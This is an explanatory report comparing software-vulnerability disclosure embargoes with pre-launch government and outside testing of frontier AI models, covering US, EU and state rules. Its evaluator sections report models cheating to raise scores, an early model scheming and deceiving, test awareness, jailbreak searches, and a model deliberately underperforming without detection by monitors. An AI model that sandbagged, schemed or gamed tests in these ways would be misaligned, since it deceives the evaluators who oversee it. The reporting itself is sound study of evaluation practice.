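OpenSSL is a free program that much of the internet uses to encrypt traffic. In March 2014 Neel Mehta, a Google employee, found a flaw in it that let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or the keys that protect the traffic. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites were vulnerable. They also reconstructed who knew what before the announcement, and the Illawarra Mercury article *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure* added some of the missing details.

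| Date | Who learned of the flaw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 21 March | Google | Patched its own servers |
| By 31 March | CloudFlare, which delivers web pages for other companies | Patched |
| 1 April | OpenSSL's core team, from Google | Prepared a fix |
| 2 April | Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, which found the flaw independently | Told Finland's national cyber security centre the next day |
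| By 4 April | Akamai, another web delivery company | Patched |
| 6 April | Red Hat, which distributes a version of the Linux operating system | E-mailed some other distributors early on 7 April |
| 7 April | SuSE, Debian and FreeBSD, among others | Had less than a day to prepare |
| Evening of 7 April | Everyone else, including Amazon's cloud business, Yahoo, Twitter, Ubuntu and Cisco | Began patching as attackers started looking for targets |

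Facebook also knew early, but it wouldn't say who had told it or when. Google declined to name the companies it had told. The flaw had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years before two groups found it within two weeks of each other. OpenSSL had intended to wait about two more days before disclosing it. A contributor to an Openwall (2014) mailing list guessed that the second report changed the team's mind, because two groups finding the same flaw made it likely that criminals had found it too.

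Critics accused Google of favouring its friends. Willy Susilo, a computer scientist at the University of Wollongong, called its conduct "quite unethical". The security analyst Patrick Gray thought the disclosure had gone about as well as any he had seen and warned that groups with advance notice "always leak like sieves". Jussi Eronen of the Finnish centre would have kept the secret longer so that more sites could patch first.

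Durumeric and colleagues found no attacks in traffic records from four sites before the announcement, but attempts began less than 24 hours after it and eventually came from almost 700 sources. All but five of the 100 most popular sites had patched within a day. Among the encrypted sites in the top million, 11% were still vulnerable after two days and 3% after almost two months. Patched sites also needed new keys, because an attacker might already have copied the old ones. Only 10% of the sites still vulnerable after two days replaced their security certificates in the following month, and 14% of those that did kept the old key.

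In an experiment three weeks after the announcement, the researchers directly warned the operators of some servers that were still vulnerable and left the others for a later wave. Over about eight days, 39.5% of the first group patched, compared with 26.8% of the second, an increase of 47%. Even after weeks of news coverage, direct warnings still prompted many operators to patch. That is encouraging for any scheme that warns the owners of exposed systems, though most of those warned did not patch in that time.

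### Meltdown and Spectre, 2017 to 2018

Google's Project Zero and several academic groups independently found flaws in the design of computer processors that could let one program read another's private data. Project Zero told the chipmaker Intel in June 2017. Because processors, operating systems and cloud services all had to change, the companies agreed to keep the flaws secret until 9 January 2018. Project Zero, which has allowed only ten exceptions to its deadlines, waited 216 days before publishing.

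The flaws didn't stay secret until the agreed date. Hints appeared in public from November. Outsiders then worked out that operating system developers were preparing patches for what looked like a serious processor flaw, and the companies announced the flaws on 3 January, SecurityWeek reported. Both CERT/CC and US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, learned of the flaws from that announcement.

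Intel (2018) defended the secrecy in a letter to members of Congress. It said it had told only companies that could help write, test or install fixes, had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January, and had seen no sign of attacks. It also judged that most industrial control systems were at low risk, and that telling the people who maintain them would have made a leak more likely without producing fixes any sooner.

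At a Senate hearing in July 2018, senators objected to who had learned of the flaws first. Intel had reportedly told customers, including Chinese companies, before it told the US government, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). Senator John Thune named Huawei as one of the Chinese companies told before the public, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*.

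In *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018), Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, called the process "reasonably successful" because the big companies had cooperated and protected many users at once. But he thought they had put too much weight on preventing a leak, which left the people defending critical infrastructure unprepared. Surprised organisations then diverted effort to these flaws from more urgent problems. Some fixes were also faulty, partly because the firms that had to adapt them had so little notice. One Windows update let any user of the computer take complete control of it, and another stopped some machines from starting.

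Manion wanted the companies to have told the US government sooner, but he recognised that this was difficult because governments are both customers and regulators, and a company that tells one has to decide whether to tell the others. Microsoft had a programme that gave qualified governments five days' notice of disclosures, but it would not have helped because the news came out six days before the planned date.

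Manion also gave a rare estimate of how often such secrets leak. Over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, he knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had told privately. The worked model of launch windows used an invented leak rate of 0.0001 per recipient per day. At that rate, 20,000 cases would produce about 90 leaks, even with one recipient per case and 45 days of secrecy. So recipients with a direct interest in secrecy seem to leak much less often than the model assumed. But Manion could count only the leaks he heard about, and he probably would not have heard about a recipient who quietly sold a flaw to an attacker.

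### Why Linux distributors keep secrets for days

Many organisations distribute their own versions of Linux, so one flaw can require dozens of them to act. Their security staff share a private mailing list. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets the rules, under which members may keep a flaw secret for at most 14 days and preferably fewer than seven. Members may use a report only to fix the flaw, and may tell only colleagues who need to know. They can't ship a fix to customers before the flaw is public, even without explaining what it fixes. Anyone who leaks must tell the list at once and investigate. To join, a distributor must have spent at least a year releasing security fixes within 10 days of flaws becoming public, since a slower one would gain little from the warning.

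A very short warning can still be useful. In 2023 Tavis Ormandy, a Google researcher, told the linux-distros list about Zenbleed, a flaw in AMD processors, two days before he published it. The list's administrator wrote in the oss-sec post *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* that members had appreciated even two days' notice over a weekend.

Manion's rule was that the more parties a case involves, the shorter the embargo has to be. Each extra party can leak, and the first to finish its patch wants to release it, which shows attackers what the others have left unfixed. Project Zero treats a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to publishing the flaw, because attackers study patches to find the flaws they fix. In 2017 the makers of OpenBSD, a small operating system, patched a set of Wi-Fi flaws called KRACK before the agreed date. The researcher who found the flaws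 had agreed to this but regretted it, and said he would tell OpenBSD later the next time. Project Zero declines most requests to share its reports with affected organisations because it has seen such sharing cause leaks and slow down patches.

### What AI had changed by late 2026

The time between a patch and the first attacks was shrinking before AI models could do much of the work. Google's security firm Mandiant calculated that it averaged 63 days for flaws exploited in 2018 and 2019, and five days for those exploited in 2023. Attackers needed less than a day for Heartbleed, which was easy to exploit, and AI could let them exploit harder flaws as quickly. Project Zero has argued that publishing an unpatched flaw rarely helps attackers, because a report usually covers only one step of an attack and the remaining work needs scarce skill. Models that can do that work weaken the argument.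 In October 2026, six Linux flaws became public before their fixes were ready, one of them with a working program for taking full control of a machine (Mascellino, 2026, *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*).

AI has also made it more likely that someone else finds a flaw during an embargo. Estimates from before AI tools varied widely. Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of secret flaws in 2017 and estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7% of them within a year. In the same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris found that a second party reported 20% of flaws in Google's Android within 90 days. On either figure, nobody else would find most flaws before Project Zero's deadline.

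In November 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, accepted new rules for reporting security bugs, drafted by Willy Tarreau. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the security team's experience that several researchers tend to find the same AI-discovered bugs at once, "often on the same day". Under the new rules, fixes for these bugs therefore go straight to the public, without an embargo. The finder tells the maintainers privately how to trigger the bug and keeps those details out of the public patch. The rules still allow private handling of urgent flaws that are easy to exploit and threaten many users.

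The maintainers haven't published a rediscovery rate, and their experience probably applies best to flaws that current tools find easily. But the effect on an embargo can be large. If each week a second person found half of the flaws that still had only one finder, three quarters would have a second finder by the end of a 14-day embargo.

Even when a fix is published immediately, users remain at risk until their distributor delivers it. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reported that Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, has moved to a two-week cycle for kernel updates because AI was uncovering flaws faster. Maintainers also have more to read. In September 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, shared a graph of the steep rise in recorded kernel flaws, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026). Under the new rules, people who use AI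 tools must test their evidence and any patch they propose, and maintainers treat reports without a working demonstration as doubtful.

Other organisations have changed less. Project Zero was still giving vendors 90 days for flaws it reported at the end of October 2026. Fox (2026) of Red Hat argued in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed doesn't override the need for a process that people run and trust. She has a point when a fix needs several companies to work together, as the fix for Meltdown did. The kernel maintainers can drop embargoes more easily because they write most of their own fixes.

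### Applying this to AI models

Manion told the Senate that disclosure between one finder and one maker was "largely a solved problem", but that cases with many makers were not. Project Zero's record mostly covers the first kind of case. Its deadline works because it puts pressure on a company that owns the code and can repair it. When a model threatens thousands of systems with different owners, there is no such company to press, and the 2024 proposal for reporting dual-use capabilities has the same problem.

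Heartbleed is a better guide to an AI launch, since the owners of hundreds of thousands of servers each had to act. Some servers were still exposed two months later, despite a finished patch and worldwide publicity, and an AI launch may give defenders no patch to install. Meltdown is more useful for judging secrecy, because even companies with strong reasons to keep quiet lost control of the timing, and officials with infrastructure to protect were the last to hear.

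A rival developer with a comparable model is like the second finder of a software vulnerability, as Codenomicon was with Heartbleed. The time a rival takes to catch up therefore corresponds to the time before a second discovery.

The methods of software security become useful again once defenders use a model to search for flaws, as companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing do. The maker of the software can fix each flaw they find, and a deadline can push it to do so sooner. The limit is then how fast makers work. In the worked model of launch windows, defenders finished 39% of their repairs in 30 days and 78% in 90. Those numbers were invented, but makers have come close to them. Of the 46 Project Zero reports from 2026 whose deadlines had passed by 3 November, they fixed 15 (33%) within 30 days and 37 (80%) within 90. Most of these makers are large companies with security teams, and the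 figures count a flaw as fixed when the maker releases a patch, before anyone has installed it. A small project with one unpaid maintainer, receiving many such reports at once, would probably take longer.

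## What governments are promised before a launch: orders, laws and agreements

Project Zero publishes how long it gives a software maker to fix a flaw and when that period starts. The main US arrangement for early access to AI models has a published period of 30 days, but the administration has kept most of the other terms secret. The European Union, California and New York publish their rules, which mostly require documents by the day of the launch.

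### Who decides, and what the 30 days lead up to

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under Section 3, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, decides whether a model passes the classified threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model". The director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A model that was poor at hacking would not be covered, even if it could help someone make a dangerous biological virus.

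Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask for this decision while a model is still in development. In the Federal Register text, the government has a covered model for the 30 days before its planned release "to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first partner.

The order sets no minimum time between partner access and general release, although news reports have often described the 30 days as time before public release. Under the order, a developer could give an electricity company the model on Monday and sell it to everyone on Tuesday. Thirty days is also a maximum, so the government's own access could last a week.

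The gap matters most for the defenders the order is supposed to help. Section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models "where appropriate". These organisations probably need the most time to prepare, but the order doesn't guarantee them any.

The order also leaves open what happens if the tests show something alarming. Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. The disclaimer prevents officials from claiming that section 3 gives them a licensing power, but it does not affect their powers under other laws, such as export controls. It is therefore narrower than the bar on such requirements described in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Under section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer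 could not rely on the disclaimer to sue.

The government had some early access to models before the June order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The agreements didn't provide for public reports of the tests, and they didn't cover other frontier developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The June order added the NSA's threshold, the 30-day limit and a government role in choosing partners.

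The Congressional Research Service noted that the order could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risk. It also noted that the order provides no new money. Developers that take part could face harder questions about a model's design and training data.

### Anthropic's shutdown and the GPT-5.6 request

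On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers. It applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, barring foreigners from using them. Researchers had found a possible way around the safeguards. Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice and couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to Quartz (2026). By 27 June the government had cleared about 100 American companies to use Mythos again, according to *White House will ad hoc decide who can individually access*. It lifted the controls at the end of the month.

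As OpenAI prepared to launch its next model, GPT-5.6, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

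There was no official threshold yet, because the order gave the agencies until 1 August to write one. The model was not in the most dangerous class by OpenAI's standard. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the largest version found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own. So the officials were comparing the model with one recent alarming case, and the public can't tell whether the model would have met the threshold the NSA later adopted.

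OpenAI complied, but argued in the same 26 June announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. This is a fair objection to any short list, because a hospital that isn't on it has to wait with everyone else.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office within the Commerce Department, then examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, so the partners had 13 days of early access, close to the "couple of weeks" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to expect. In the worked model of launch windows, which uses an invented repair curve, about 19% of repairs are finished within 13 days.

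### Who chooses the trusted partners

Under the order, developers and officials choose the partners together. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, while Axios described the partners as government-approved. A company has much more control if it only sends officials a list than if it needs their approval.

In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Trump administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models (reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had picked the members of their own programmes for defenders, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. One source expected future programmes to need explicit government approval for each partner. Another said the new clearinghouse for software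 flaws would put the White House in charge of access.

A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The scope of a release presumably includes who gets the model, so the denial contradicts the reports. The reports rely on anonymous sources, but OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the preview at the government's request. The reports came soon after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's models off the market. A company in OpenAI's position could legally have refused a White House request, but it would have had good reason to fear the consequences.

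Critics on the right and left have called the result a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, argued in June that the voluntary programme amounted to involuntary preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the left, made the same case in August. In it, Adam Conner warned of hypothetical cases in which a president secretly gives one party's national committee early access before an election and refuses the other, or holds back one company's model while a favoured competitor launches. He also conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

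Conner would keep a power to restrict models but wants Congress to put it into law. Under his plan, the executive branch could temporarily block a model but would have to disclose the block and face review by the courts and possibly an override by Congress. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic, which involved 90 minutes' notice and weeks of private negotiation, had none of these checks that the public could see.

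### The framework finished in August

The White House completed the framework by its 1 August deadline, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials presented it to more than a dozen companies. Parts of it are known because people briefed on the meetings talked to reporters.

Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither phrase clearly. The order's test is somewhat different, since it mentions only cyber abilities. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. They would have to store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them.

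The word "store" matters because if the government holds its own copy of the weights, a thief who got into its systems could take the whole model. Outside testers usually don't hold a copy. The Congressional Research Service had already warned that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems would attract attackers.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testers then examine a nearly finished model, so their results apply to the one people will use. But the developer has little time to change it, and a serious finding would come when a delay is hardest. The order itself lets a developer ask about a model still under development, which would give everyone earlier warning.

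The framework doesn't cover open-weight models. According to Axios, it states explicitly that it doesn't restrict open models once they are released. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering extending it to open-weight models. A voluntary scheme would still depend on the developer's goodwill, and Chinese developers produce many of the strongest open-weight models. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that American companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about.

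OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra after the framework was finished. It was the first model OpenAI placed in its "critical" class for cyber risk, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had reviewed it. He stressed that the review was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it."

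OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Partners were therefore due to have the most dangerous model OpenAI had yet classified for only days before its wider release. But the company also planned to limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. This may protect defenders better than a short wait, since they keep their head start on those abilities after the general public gets the rest of the model.

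In September, more than 25 organisations of the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, the latest firm date for its status (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, in *Lawfare*). The White House may have released it by early December, but it had told reporters in August that it didn't plan to.

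### The case for secrecy, and the case against

The administration argues that companies will share their models more readily, and launch them sooner, under a voluntary process than under a regulator. The order's opening section promises not to stifle innovation with burdensome rules. Some of the president's allies still thought officials had gone too far. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the country's strategy for winning the AI race.

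The argument for confidentiality is strongest for the NSA's tests. If a test of hacking skill were published, developers could train a model to do badly on it, and attackers could learn which abilities the government fears. Confidential handling also protects the developer's trade secrets during the review. But the order classifies only the tests and the threshold, not the framework. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official claimed discretion over what to publish but gave no example of harm that publication would do.

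Publishing the procedure and the conditions for partners would reveal little about any model. The private mailing list where Linux distributors share unfixed flaws has public membership rules but keeps the flaws secret. Journals likewise tell reporters what credentials they need to see embargoed papers. By contrast, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said trusted partner status might be one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, and reported great confusion about the programme outside the administration.

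Secrecy also favors some companies over others. The largest developers commented on the draft and attended the briefing, while the White House generally left out smaller and open-source firms. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry didn't know which models were covered or who the partners were. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a firm that was not briefed would have to decide whether to volunteer without having read the terms. The immediate harm is probably small because many of these firms have models too weak to be covered, but it would grow as their models improved.

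Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that nobody outside the NSA can catch its mistakes, because the agency both helps set the threshold and decides which models pass it. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (home of the CERT Coordination Center), as independent assessors. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

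These centres have the staff and the secure buildings, and they receive no income from the developers they would assess. But they depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they were checking. An extra reviewer would also use up some of the 30 days. Publishing the partner criteria is the easier reform because it would use none of that time.

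### What the EU, California and New York require

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law that places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Developers plan how much computing they will use well ahead, so this notice can reach the Commission months before launch. Officials learn from it that a large model is coming, but little about what the model can do.

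The Commission published the details in a code of practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. A signatory must write a safety framework and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model by the time it goes on the market. The report describes the developer's risk assessment, its test results and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer acting in good faith may send an interim version at launch and the full report up to 15 working days later.

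The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these enforcement powers. It does not give the Commission a routine testing period before each launch.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report on each new model no later than its deployment. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and their model reports must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in them. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

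SB 53 covers unreleased models only by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Officials could therefore learn of a dangerous model while only the developer's staff were using it, but the law doesn't require them to warn hospitals or power companies. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

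New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Rule | Can a developer refuse? | Notice before launch | Report | Use of the model before launch |
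| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes, on paper | The developer may ask whether its model is covered | None required | Government for up to 30 days, then trusted partners for an unspecified time |
| EU AI Act and its code | No, though signing the code is optional | Within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold, or of knowing that the model will reach it | To the AI Office by launch, or up to 15 working days later with an interim version | No routine access; the Commission can demand it for an evaluation |
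| California's SB 53 | No | No notice of a launch; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Published by launch | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | No notice of a launch | Published by launch | None |

Only the US order is designed to give outsiders access to a model before launch, and it is the one that developers can legally ignore. A report published on launch day can help defenders choose what to protect first, but attackers can read it and use the model that same day. The European notice comes early enough that defenders could begin preparing if the Commission asked the developer about the model's abilities and passed them the answers.

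The state laws may not last in their present form. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it found too burdensome, and his administration considered using federal grants to press states to drop them, according to Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Developers disagree about what should replace the current arrangements. OpenAI wants one national standard to replace state laws. Anthropic supports mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, and it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something equally strong. Google proposes an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, to check voluntary audits.

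## What outside evaluators have been able to do before launches

Developers let outsiders test unreleased models under private agreements well before Executive Order 14409. The US and British government institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, but they published their joint reports in late 2024, 28 days after the first model came out and 13 days after the second. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. That count includes all types of research, so it doesn't show how many systems the institute studied before launch.

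### How long testers get

METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025, and about four weeks with GPT-5 that summer. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive people, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before launch. The model's output mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment without much more work. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days. A tester of the older GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of that model's dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

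Evaluators can run existing tests in a few weeks, but building new ones takes longer, and models now outgrow tests quickly. In April 2026 AISI reported results for Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI then had to build harder networks to measure the next models.

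Testing before launch has sometimes led a developer to change a model. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because it found that the model schemed and deceived very often. Anthropic traced much of the problem to training data it had left out by mistake, and corrected the model before launching it in May 2025. That summer, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, CAISI, the US testing office, found two flaws in it that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

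| Model and launch | Outside tester | Access before launch | Safeguards during tests | Main finding | Effect on the launch | Results published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | About 3 weeks | Not relevant to these tests | Sometimes cheated to raise its score | None known | Launch day |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo Research | Not stated | Not relevant to these tests | An early version often schemed | Anthropic corrected the model first | Launch day |
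| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | About 4 weeks | Not relevant to these tests | Catastrophic risk unlikely by the routes tested | None known | Launch day |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | Not relevant to these tests | Too aware of testing for a formal assessment | None known | Launch day |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AISI | Not stated | Not stated | Finished a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts | None known; Anthropic restricted the release itself | April 2026 |
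| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | CAISI | Within a 13-day partner preview | Not stated | Not stated | Partners got the model first | No CAISI report known |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and four other firms | Not stated | Off for biology tests, on for jailbreak tests | Much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI slowed the release after its own tests | Launch day |
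| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI | Not stated | Off | Broke into a hardened network in every completed run | None, since both were already out | 1 December 2026 |

Safeguards against misuse have little effect on the work of METR and Apollo, which mostly study what a model can do and how it behaves on tasks it doesn't refuse. The safeguards are a serious obstacle in tests of hacking or biology, because when a model refuses to answer, evaluators can't learn what it could do if someone got around the refusal.

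### What GPT-6 Astra's testers could see

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report issued with the model, gives the fullest recent account of outside testing. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received the model with OpenAI's blocking filters off, plus a version trained not to refuse. The version trained not to refuse reached 83% of the published performance on six tasks that involved rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio also tested a version with safeguards, which refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66% for Sol.

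Four private firms looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals. OpenAI told them which layer of its defences had blocked each attempt, information that customers don't get. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to get past the rules without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added defences against them. Its staff could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and one part of their search alone used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a high-end chip. The outside firms' failure to find a qualifying jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none existed.

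Testers also have to consider whether a model is deliberately underperforming. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so undetected, even by monitors built to catch that behaviour. OpenAI has no comparable evidence that Astra does this unprompted. Still, low scores on a short outside test are weaker evidence than they used to be that a model lacks a capability, especially if the tester can't see the model's reasoning.

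### The December 2026 result, by date

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached its "critical" level for hacking. On 1 September it confirmed the rating and described its safeguards, and on 3 September it published the system card and began the release. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

AISI, the British institute, published its results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December, 89 days after GPT-6 Astra's release. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra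 was $168.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. It is a better guide to what would happen if someone defeated the safeguards or a rival released a similar model without them.

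It is harder to establish when AISI got access. Ordinary customers can't turn off the safeguards, so the institute must have had a special arrangement, which could have begun before or after the launches. The testing itself need not have taken long. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the winning run took five hours. At that speed, 12 runs would take two and a half days even one after another. Building the network, checking the results and writing them up probably took much longer.

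Constantin also reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised AISI on its networks, told organisations to reassess their resilience now. That advice came about three months after GPT-6 Astra launched. British organisations had some warning, since OpenAI had announced the critical rating itself. But a hospital's board may be more willing to act on a government's warning than on a company's description of its own product, and the government's advice came too late to help anyone prepare for the launch.

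### The US request concerning Britain

On 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had launched the model without first giving AISI access. It was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to add more partners, including foreign ones.

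The likely reason emerged two weeks later, on 24 September, when Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in *Politico* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day. It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. A senior official told *Politico* that the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. The official gave the reason "because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy hadn't previously kept Anthropic's models from reaching AISI before release.

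On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the request. Reuters repeated this in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), but got no immediate comment from the White House or the two companies. Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the British government was by then preparing to push for international regulation of AI. The December results on two OpenAI models fit the reported reversal but don't prove it, since AISI might have received either model some other way.

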